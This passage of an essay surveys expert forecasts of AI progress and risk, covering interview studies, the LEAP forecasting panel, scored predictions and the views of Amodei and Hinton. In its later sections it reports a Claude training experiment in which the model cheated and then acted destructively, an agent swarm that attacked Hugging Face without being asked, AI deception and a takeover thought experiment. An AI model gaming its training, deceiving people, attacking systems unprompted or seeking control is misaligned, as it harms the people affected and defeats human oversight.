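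This is evidence for the clear path, but mainly for the half of research that is execution. Jerry Tworek, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, described the same split in an August 2026 interview reported by 许 in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*. He thought AI agents executed clear instructions superbly but were not yet good at open-ended exploration or forming precise hypotheses. He still expected human researchers to play an important part for only about two more years.

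Tworek also thinks the main bottleneck is the transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models. His new company uses AI agents to look for a replacement, which gives him a commercial reason to say this. Although he gives an early date, he would count as a sceptic in a survey that asked whether current approaches suffice.

### How worried they were

Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other danger worse. As one participant put it, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. The abstract also lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but that concern came up in only six transcripts.

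The two leading concerns are both about speed, so the expectation of fast progress was a large part of what worried many of these participants. The participants with minimal concern were largely academics, and they often gave the same technical constraints as their reason. A field-wide total such as AAAI's 76 percent can't show this link between expectations and concern.

Field and colleagues don't report how many people held each combination of views, but their totals imply some minimums. Of the 21 participants with a clear view on the path to AI that matches human AI researchers, nine did not expect scaling trends to lead all the way there. Twenty of all 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks, so at least four of those nine did. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, and at least 11 of those (16 + 20 − 25) came from people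 who ranked the risk among the most severe. People can hold both views if they think an explosion is unlikely but among the worst possibilities, or if they fear automated research even when it speeds up progress only moderately.

The figure of 20 may overstate how alarmed people were. Claude sorted participants into minimal concern, serious risk and primary AI risk, and the 20 may combine the upper two levels. Before asking about risk, Field asked about an intelligence explosion and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research produces superintelligence within a year. He described the scenario to anyone who hadn't read it, and these questions could have brought dangers to mind. Recruitment may also have raised the number, since friends and contacts of people in a safety programme probably worry more than the average researcher. Participants generally said their colleagues felt the same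 way, but those reports are second-hand.

Later evidence shows that many company employees hold this combination of expectation and worry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, though it called the resulting acceleration hard to predict. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The signatories chose themselves, so their number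 is weak evidence of how typical they are.

### Why company and university researchers might differ

Some participants thought company researchers were more confident because of direct experience. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and all the objections from those years, which "just turned out to be false". If this is right, researchers should become more confident after they join a company, and company staff should make better forecasts than outsiders. The gap should also widen if companies stop releasing their best models, which half of the 20 participants with a clear view on this expected them to do.

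Outsiders' forecasts have at times been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on its panel predicted a top score of 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026, and that a model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. But the panel included people who work in the industry, so its median can't show that working at an AI company makes forecasts more accurate.

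Another explanation is that "deep believers" leave universities for the companies, which also offer large salaries and research budgets, while doubters stay. If so, people's views should differ before they change jobs and shift little afterwards. The mixed views of the four former company researchers would fit this explanation if doubters are also more likely to leave the companies, but four people are too few to establish much.

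The more sceptical participants pointed to financial incentives, since companies answer to investors who reward big promises. But most of the company researchers still saw a clear path when interviewed anonymously, and they should have sounded more cautious if they were merely repeating a sales pitch. That is evidence against deliberate exaggeration, but people whose income depends on rapid progress may still come to believe in it sincerely, and Field thinks many of them do.

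Academic culture might have the opposite effect. One professor said that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a PhD student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Conitzer and Russell described a similar habit in the AAAI report. If the culture only stops academics from speaking, anonymity should have brought their answers closer to those of company staff. Their views should shift as the subject becomes respectable if the culture shapes what they believe. The subject may already be becoming respectable, since ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. The academics may still be right, because the habit of criticism also helps people catch bad arguments.

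In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) suggests a reason for the division that the participants did not mention. He argues that company researchers see enormous gains in engineering and conclude that AI will soon be better than they are at their whole job. He agrees that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, but doubts that this will make the models themselves "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, researchers' confidence should depend on the kind of work they do, so a university researcher who spends all day on engineering should be about as confident as one at OpenAI.

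Field's interviews don't show which of these explanations is right, and several could be true at once. He spoke to each person once, so he couldn't see whether anyone's views changed after moving between a university and a company. The two groups also differed in more than their employer. Most of the academics were PhD students, while all the frontier-company participants were research scientists. Participants familiar with research communities in China, Germany and the United Kingdom reported widespread scepticism there, so part of the division may be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. Field also looked for people who had published critiques of the intelligence explosion. Academics have more reason to publish such papers, so his search may have skewed the academic group towards scepticism.

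## The expert forecasting panel of 2025 and 2026, and how forecasts have fared

Most of the answers in these surveys can't be marked right or wrong yet, because they concern events decades away or have no date. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to address this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025 it has sent the same group of people a new set of questions roughly every month. Some of the forecasts can be checked within a year or two, and the institute repeats some questions to see whether people change their minds.

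### Who sits on the panel

*Introducing LEAP* lists about 340 experts on the initial panel: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Policy specialists outnumber computer scientists, so the panel's median doesn't measure what AI researchers think. The mix of professions may have little effect on the forecasts, though. When the institute compared the professional groups in pairs on each question about progress, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

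Sixty superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions as the experts. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population. In the first three waves, superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69 percent of the forecasts about progress, and where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of those forecasts.

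### A vote share reported as a probability

In the first wave, the institute described a slow, an intermediate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, condenses years of research into days or weeks, and outperforms any software engineer.

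Experts estimated what percentage of panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each future as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. The institute first reported the 23 percent figure as the chance of rapid progress, although the experts were not estimating how likely each future was.

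An expert's forecast of rapid's vote share can differ from the probability she gives to rapid getting the most votes. Suppose one expert is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose rapid and that most of the others will choose moderate. She answers 23, although she sees no chance that rapid will get the most votes. A second expert thinks the panel will be unanimous, with a 23 percent chance that everyone chooses rapid. He also answers 23 if he gives the average of the possible results, but 0 if he gives the most likely one. The published average doesn't show which of these views a panelist holds. At best, it's the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 would choose rapid.

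A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), made this objection in November, and another forum writer, titotal, helped persuade the institute of it. One of the institute's authors had defended the format, arguing that asking panelists to predict the panel's answers makes it possible to reward accuracy on a question with no objective test. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but the answer still isn't a probability. In early December the institute corrected its report, which now reports that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose rapid.

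The same critic complained that even the slow scenario was "extremely aggressive" and that panelists had no option for stagnation. When even the lowest option is high, panelists may give higher forecasts than they otherwise would. The institute's author replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

The critic's complaint has not held up well on programming and mathematics. By May 2026 the best models had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, beyond the slow scenario's eight, although the test tasks are tidier than freelance work. AI has also found new solutions to very hard problems in mathematics. But the scenario may still be too fast on household robots. It has them making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030, and the critic pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect such robots until mid-2032.

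### AGI by 2050, if it comes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Here AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote describes AGI differently, as beating the top human on the vast majority of such tasks, which is harder.)

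The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. This forecast also depends on what panelists will say, but it is a probability because experts estimated the chance that more than half would agree.

If AGI does come, the median expert's forecast is a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will come at all, with a median date of 2047. Because the experts' dates assume that AGI comes, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent, which happens around 2057 if the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

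The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a date of 2047 for machines that could do every task, including physical ones. LEAP's experts gave a later date for what looks like an easier target, even after three more years of progress. The respondents were different, and LEAP also requires a product on the market and a majority who agree about it, but the comparison is still a reason not to treat either date as precise.

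Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (a technology of the century) and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among all participants, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15 percent went up by more than one, and 11 percent went down by more than one.

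That is a small change, given that models did much better than the panel had predicted on several tests during those nine months. Perhaps panelists thought the tests had little to do with AI's importance to society, or perhaps people are slow to revise broad opinions.

The panel came closest to addressing scaling when it considered which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's summary of the wave mentions this question but doesn't rank the answers, so readers can't tell from it whether panelists put more weight on computing power or on new methods.

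### Catastrophe in a slow world and a fast one

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, asked about disasters in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes one, first if progress up to 2030 is slow and then if it is rapid:

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
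|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the figures were 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The earlier surveys compared people who expected fast progress with people who didn't, and the two groups could differ in many other ways. In this panel, the same people considered both scenarios, and the typical expert thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely over the century. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The concern about fast progress that Field and colleagues heard in their interviews therefore extends well beyond AI researchers.

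The forecasts are conditional on the speed of progress, though, whatever the method behind it. The rapid column applies to someone who thinks language models are a dead end but expects a better approach by 2029. The slow column is for people who expect the missing advances to take a long time.

The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Even a system that isn't very capable could cause such errors if people trust it too much.

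The institute planned to devote its next wave to AI's benefits.

### Forecasts that have come due

METR, a group that tests AI models, also measures time horizons at 80 percent success, a stricter standard than the usual 50 percent. When Wave 8 opened, the best model's 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

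The longer forecast looks worse. The median expert gave an eight-hour horizon a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it the same chance by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may not have calculated when the trend would reach eight hours.

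The panel had made a similar mistake in late 2025, on the hard programming test where a model soon beat the panel's forecast for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the model, GPT-5.2, scored 33 percent, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. But progress can look more dramatic than it is on a test with only 15 problems. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

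In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and Todd includes himself among those who underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher score than most panelists expected. Models scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

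Todd's account of his error may apply to other people. He had expected scores to rise by a steady number of points. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a low score that has just doubled can be a sign of much larger gains to come. He had also thought the faster trend since 2024 might fall back towards the old one, but it didn't.

The Millennium Prize Problems are among the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on the panel's first waves, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30 percent or less. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though formal validation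 could take several years.

Even if the solution holds up, a forecast of 60 percent isn't wrong because the event happened. What looks wrong is the timing. If the chance was the same every year, 60 percent over 15 years works out at

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent a year. The Navier–Stokes result came little more than a year after the forecast. Most experts probably thought the chance would grow over time, in which case they would have given the first year even less than 6 percent. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027. One of the few people to predict such a result was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

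AI researchers had expected even slower progress. AI Impacts has now released results from its fourth survey, of December 2024, and Todd reports that the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. In the 2023 survey, the forecast was that AI would take 22 years to routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, which meets that milestone on any reasonable reading. High-level machine intelligence, the survey's main milestone, has not arrived. Respondents in 2016 gave it only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence is consistent with their forecast.

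In Wave 5 the institute asked superforecasters when AI would match them on its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter as a forecasting company, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers and that the full report was more nuanced than the institute's summary. In July the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the benchmark (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

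All these misses are in the same direction, but they aren't independent. A model that gets better at long chains of reasoning will do better at mathematics, programming and forecasting, so one mistake about the general trend could produce most of the misses. People also write benchmark questions about abilities they expect to change, and the sceptics might have done better on questions about other skills, such as plumbing.

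### Who was too fast, and who was about right

The forecasters who best predicted AI benchmark results in 2025 already expected AGI soon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the predictions of 421 people who took a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of that year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

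| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
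| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated how quickly AI would improve at software repair and how quickly public concern would grow, but underestimated the pace of most other changes. Their revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, though Epoch AI calculates that a better one would have closed only part of the gap between forecast and actual revenue.

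The panel's worst forecast about danger was a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had argued that a model would struggle to invent a new threat, but they underestimated the chance that a model would earn the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. A researcher who thinks language models lack originality could make the same mistake about misuse.

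Within this group, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. Epoch AI also points out that two people can agree about next year's scores but differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about whether the tests measure progress towards it. A good record on benchmarks is therefore limited evidence that someone is right about AGI.

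The heads of AI companies mostly expected progress sooner than it came, though Todd thinks they were only slightly off. He estimates that what they expected in six months has tended to take six to 18 months. Some forecasts were further off. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

*AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid automation that Field discussed with his interviewees, was also too fast overall. In February 2026, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July they revised this to about 75 percent, a rate at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. But the scenario was too slow on revenue. It put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion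 a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since changed its own forecasts a good deal. One milestone it forecasts is the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change.

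The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sentinel, another forecasting group, also shortened its timelines in November.

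Most of the November change came from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and its guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is consistent with 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

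METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the low end, the same calculation gives 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, a much smaller surprise. Lifland and colleagues checked their result with several simpler extrapolations. Most also pointed to 2027, but some use figures that Anthropic's staff reported about themselves. Lifland's group wrote quickly and admits that it doesn't know why its earlier model failed. Its new dates deserve attention because it has published its misses in both directions, but a better measurement at one company could change them again.

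### How much of the credit belongs to scaling

These outcomes are evidence against forecasts of slow progress, including the typical panel expert's. They are much weaker evidence about scaling, because companies changed several things at once. Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, March 2025) names four drivers of progress: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, more computation during use, and software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks as an agent.

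The best argument for scaling is that all four drivers convert computing power into ability. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* was about search and learning in general, and a model that tries many lines of reasoning and learns from the ones that succeed does both. Todd predicted that the four drivers would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. People who thought language models lacked something essential for original work had reason to expect the models to stall before reaching unsolved problems in mathematics, but the models didn't stall. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, doubted in 2025 that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge. He changed his mind when they began to solve open problems, and observed that they "continue to improve dramatically with increasing computation".

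A sceptic can reply that progress sped up when the method changed. Todd dates the faster trend from 2024, about when companies began to train reasoning models. Better text prediction can't explain o3's lead over GPT-4o, and it wasn't enough to make GPT-4.5 worth its cost. This evidence suggests that a company that had only built larger text predictors would be well behind today's leaders.

The sceptic can add that the biggest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward. Epoch AI makes a related point about RE-Bench, whose tasks are "clean" and give quick feedback, unlike research on a real system with millions of lines of code. More computing power may help less with abilities that are hard to grade, such as judging which research question is worth asking. The researchers Field interviewed often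 expected this kind of judgement to be the harder part of their work.

The sceptic seems right on the narrow point that larger models and more text would not have been enough by themselves. But researchers found the additions within a few years and made them work on the same kind of network, which counts against the view that the missing pieces called for a fundamentally different design. Branwen's weak scaling hypothesis, which leaves researchers to find the right algorithms, fits this history fairly well.

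It will probably become harder to tell whether progress comes from scaling or from new methods. If METR is even roughly right about Anthropic, AI is now responsible for much of the acceleration in AI research, so computing power helps produce new methods as well as larger models. If AI agents discovered a replacement for today's architecture, sceptics could say they were right that a new one was needed, and believers could say that scaling had led to it.

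## Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, who expect current methods to go far and fear the result

Surveys and panels seldom record the reasons for people's expectations, but Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton have explained at length how their high expectations of current methods lead them to fear the result. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and worked on the 2020 scaling laws at OpenAI. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

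### What Amodei saw in early models

Amodei traces his view to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he dates to 2017, two years before Sutton's essay. He described it in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In the document, he argued that clever techniques matter little and seven things matter a lot. Four are the amount of computing power, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth is a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and the last two keep the numbers inside the network stable.

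His evidence came from OpenAI's first language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of fiction, and getting better at fiction didn't help it much with other text. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to generalise. When Amodei gave the model a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect performing a linear regression. It did this badly, but nobody had trained it to do so. Even so, he recalls giving the idea only about a 50 percent chance in 2019.

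Amodei's case for further gains rests mostly on the record since then. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that public opinion swings between "hitting a wall" and the next big breakthrough while measured abilities climb smoothly. He granted that the trend might not continue. A long record is a good reason to expect more gains next year, but no settled theory explains the trend, so the record can't show where it will end.

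### Reinforcement learning as more of the same

Patel objected that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that it scales just like pretraining. Other companies have published results in which each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to a model's score on mathematics contests. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks.

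Amodei also thinks reinforcement learning is developing as the early GPT models did. GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction, and GPT-2, trained on a wider range of text, had more general abilities. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests and has since spread to code and many other tasks, and he expects this broader training to produce general ability too.

If Amodei is right, the sceptic's point that progress sped up when the method changed is much weaker. His document also covered systems that had learned to play games by reinforcement learning, so he did not have to stretch his hypothesis to fit the new models. But the hypothesis was so broad that almost any new training method could count as another goal that works at scale, which makes it hard to say what would have proved him wrong. The evidence for reinforcement learning is also harder for outsiders to check, because much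 of it is inside Anthropic.

### The gaps he admits, and his dates

Amodei calls it a "genuine puzzle" that models need trillions of words when people need far fewer, though he guesses that it doesn't matter. His explanation is that a brain starts life with structure from evolution, while a network starts from random numbers. Training therefore has to produce some of what evolution gives people, as well as some of what they learn.

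As a way for models to learn on the job, he points to the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and models adapt well to the text in their context. He thinks this and broad training may be enough for what he calls powerful AI, and that there is a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway. Patel was unconvinced, and still hires people for simple text tasks because a model that does a job seven times out of ten can't improve with coaching as an employee would.

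Amodei's main remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He is almost sure that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to this work, because he already sees this happening. He also expects the physical world and slow institutions to delay AI's effects, and says intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

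Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks at anything people do on a computer, and runs as millions of copies. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further. The next month he gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and roughly even odds within one to three. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the scaling laws held for another year or two, that would probably be enough to produce it. The early end of his range has slipped by about a year since 2024, and it is too early to test his ten-year forecast.

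### From expectation to fear

*The Adolescence of Technology* describes a hypothetical country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, that appears around 2027 and takes ten actions for each of ours. Amodei thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he asks whether it would make that choice.

Amodei rejects the argument that advanced AI will inevitably seek power, which he considers too theoretical. In his experience, models don't pursue a single goal, and they take on a range of humanlike characters from their training text. He worries about how unpredictable training is. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then started to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The destructive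 behavior stopped when researchers told it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments. Developers can fix a problem like this once they know about it, but Amodei suspects there are many more, and that some will be discovered too late.

None of this depends on scaling, since an equally capable system with a new architecture could be just as dangerous and perhaps harder to predict. Scaling matters to Amodei's argument because it determines how much time is left and what researchers can usefully study. If powerful AI is a year or two away, researchers have only that long to learn to control it. If it is "likely similar to today's LLMs in form", as he expects, what they learn from Claude should carry over. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he compared safety work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria,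 and called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

He also changed his position on speed in that essay. In January he had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In June he asked for laws that would let governments block models that fail safety tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In September he wrote that companies must slow down without halting training. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety work.

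One reason Amodei changed his position was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In February he had guessed that coding models made Anthropic's work only 15 to 20 percent faster. The other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His January essay had said that stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger measures, so the change is less of a reversal than it looks.

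In November Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). He did not say where the limits should be.

Recursive self-improvement complicates Amodei's argument. It brings powerful AI closer, which makes safety work more urgent, but an AI that designs its successors may make them quite different from today's models. If so, research on Claude would be a less reliable guide to the systems he fears most.

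### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton had long assumed that the brain learned better than any computer model, and that models would improve as they became more like it. In early 2023 he stopped believing this. In May he told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so.

One reason for Hinton's view was that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, even though he put the largest language models at a trillion connections at most and the brain has about 100 trillion. He told *MIT Technology Review* that these models might therefore have a better learning algorithm than ours. He meant backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors.

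The other reason was that digital models can share what they learn. Thousands of identical copies can each study different data, work out how their connections should change, and average the changes, so every copy learns from all the data. People can't do this because each brain is wired differently, and one person's connection strengths would be useless to another. They have to rely on language, which Hinton estimates carries about a hundred bits per sentence, while copies of a model with a trillion connections can exchange a trillion numbers at a time.

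The comparison of size shows that networks can store a great deal in few connections, but it doesn't show that they learn quickly, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person has read. Hinton's answer, which resembles Amodei's, is that the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples.

Hinton argues that language models have to understand a sentence to predict its next word well, in reply to critics who say that the models merely predict the next word. On *60 Minutes* in October 2023, he described a riddle he had given GPT-4. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. One riddle proves little, because a model may solve it and fail a similar one.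 But Hinton also thinks that understanding works the same way in people and models, which both turn words into sets of features and learn how those features interact. A small network he trained on two family trees in the 1980s developed features for a person's generation and branch of the family, which nobody had programmed into it.

A machine that plans well could be dangerous whether or not it understands anything, so Hinton's fear doesn't depend on his being right about understanding. He accepts the argument from instrumental convergence and expects systems that can set their own subgoals to seek control. He also knows of very few cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. His usual example of such a case is a baby controlling its mother.

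In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years. He has said that his own estimate would be above 50 percent, but that he lowers it because other experts are less worried. In August 2025 he told CNN that a reasonable bet was that AGI would arrive in five to 20 years. That December he said he was probably more worried than when he left Google, because AI had progressed even faster than he expected, notably at reasoning and deceiving people.

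Hinton's reasons for worry depend less on scaling than Amodei's do. Copies of a digital network can pool what they learn, whatever its architecture, and his worry about control applies to anything smarter than us. Only his predicted dates depend much on current methods continuing to improve. He too wants safety work to start now, while people are still in charge, and has suggested that companies use about a third of their computing power for it. He has also proposed building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby, though he admits he doesn't know how.

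### Who gains from predicting powerful AI

Amodei sells the technology he warns about. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt thinks companies have made huge investments that "have to pay off", and that their bosses warn of danger to make everyone dependent on them. He parodies their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). Fortune reported in August 2025 that Amodei had denied wanting to control the industry and had told an interviewer he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer.

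Amodei has a conflict of interest. Anthropic, which he runs, listed its shares on November 19, 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). The company told investors in its filing that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next". Two months earlier, Amodei had given the same feedback loop as a reason to slow down.

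Self-interest is a good explanation for predictions that AI will soon be very capable, although Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that sincere optimists are also more likely to join AI companies. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the policies Amodei supports. Strict rules can protect large companies from small rivals, but the California and New York laws that Anthropic supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A government with the power to block unsafe models could also block Anthropic's. A slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt Anthropic less, and Amodei does argue that coordination would let companies keep their commercial advantage.

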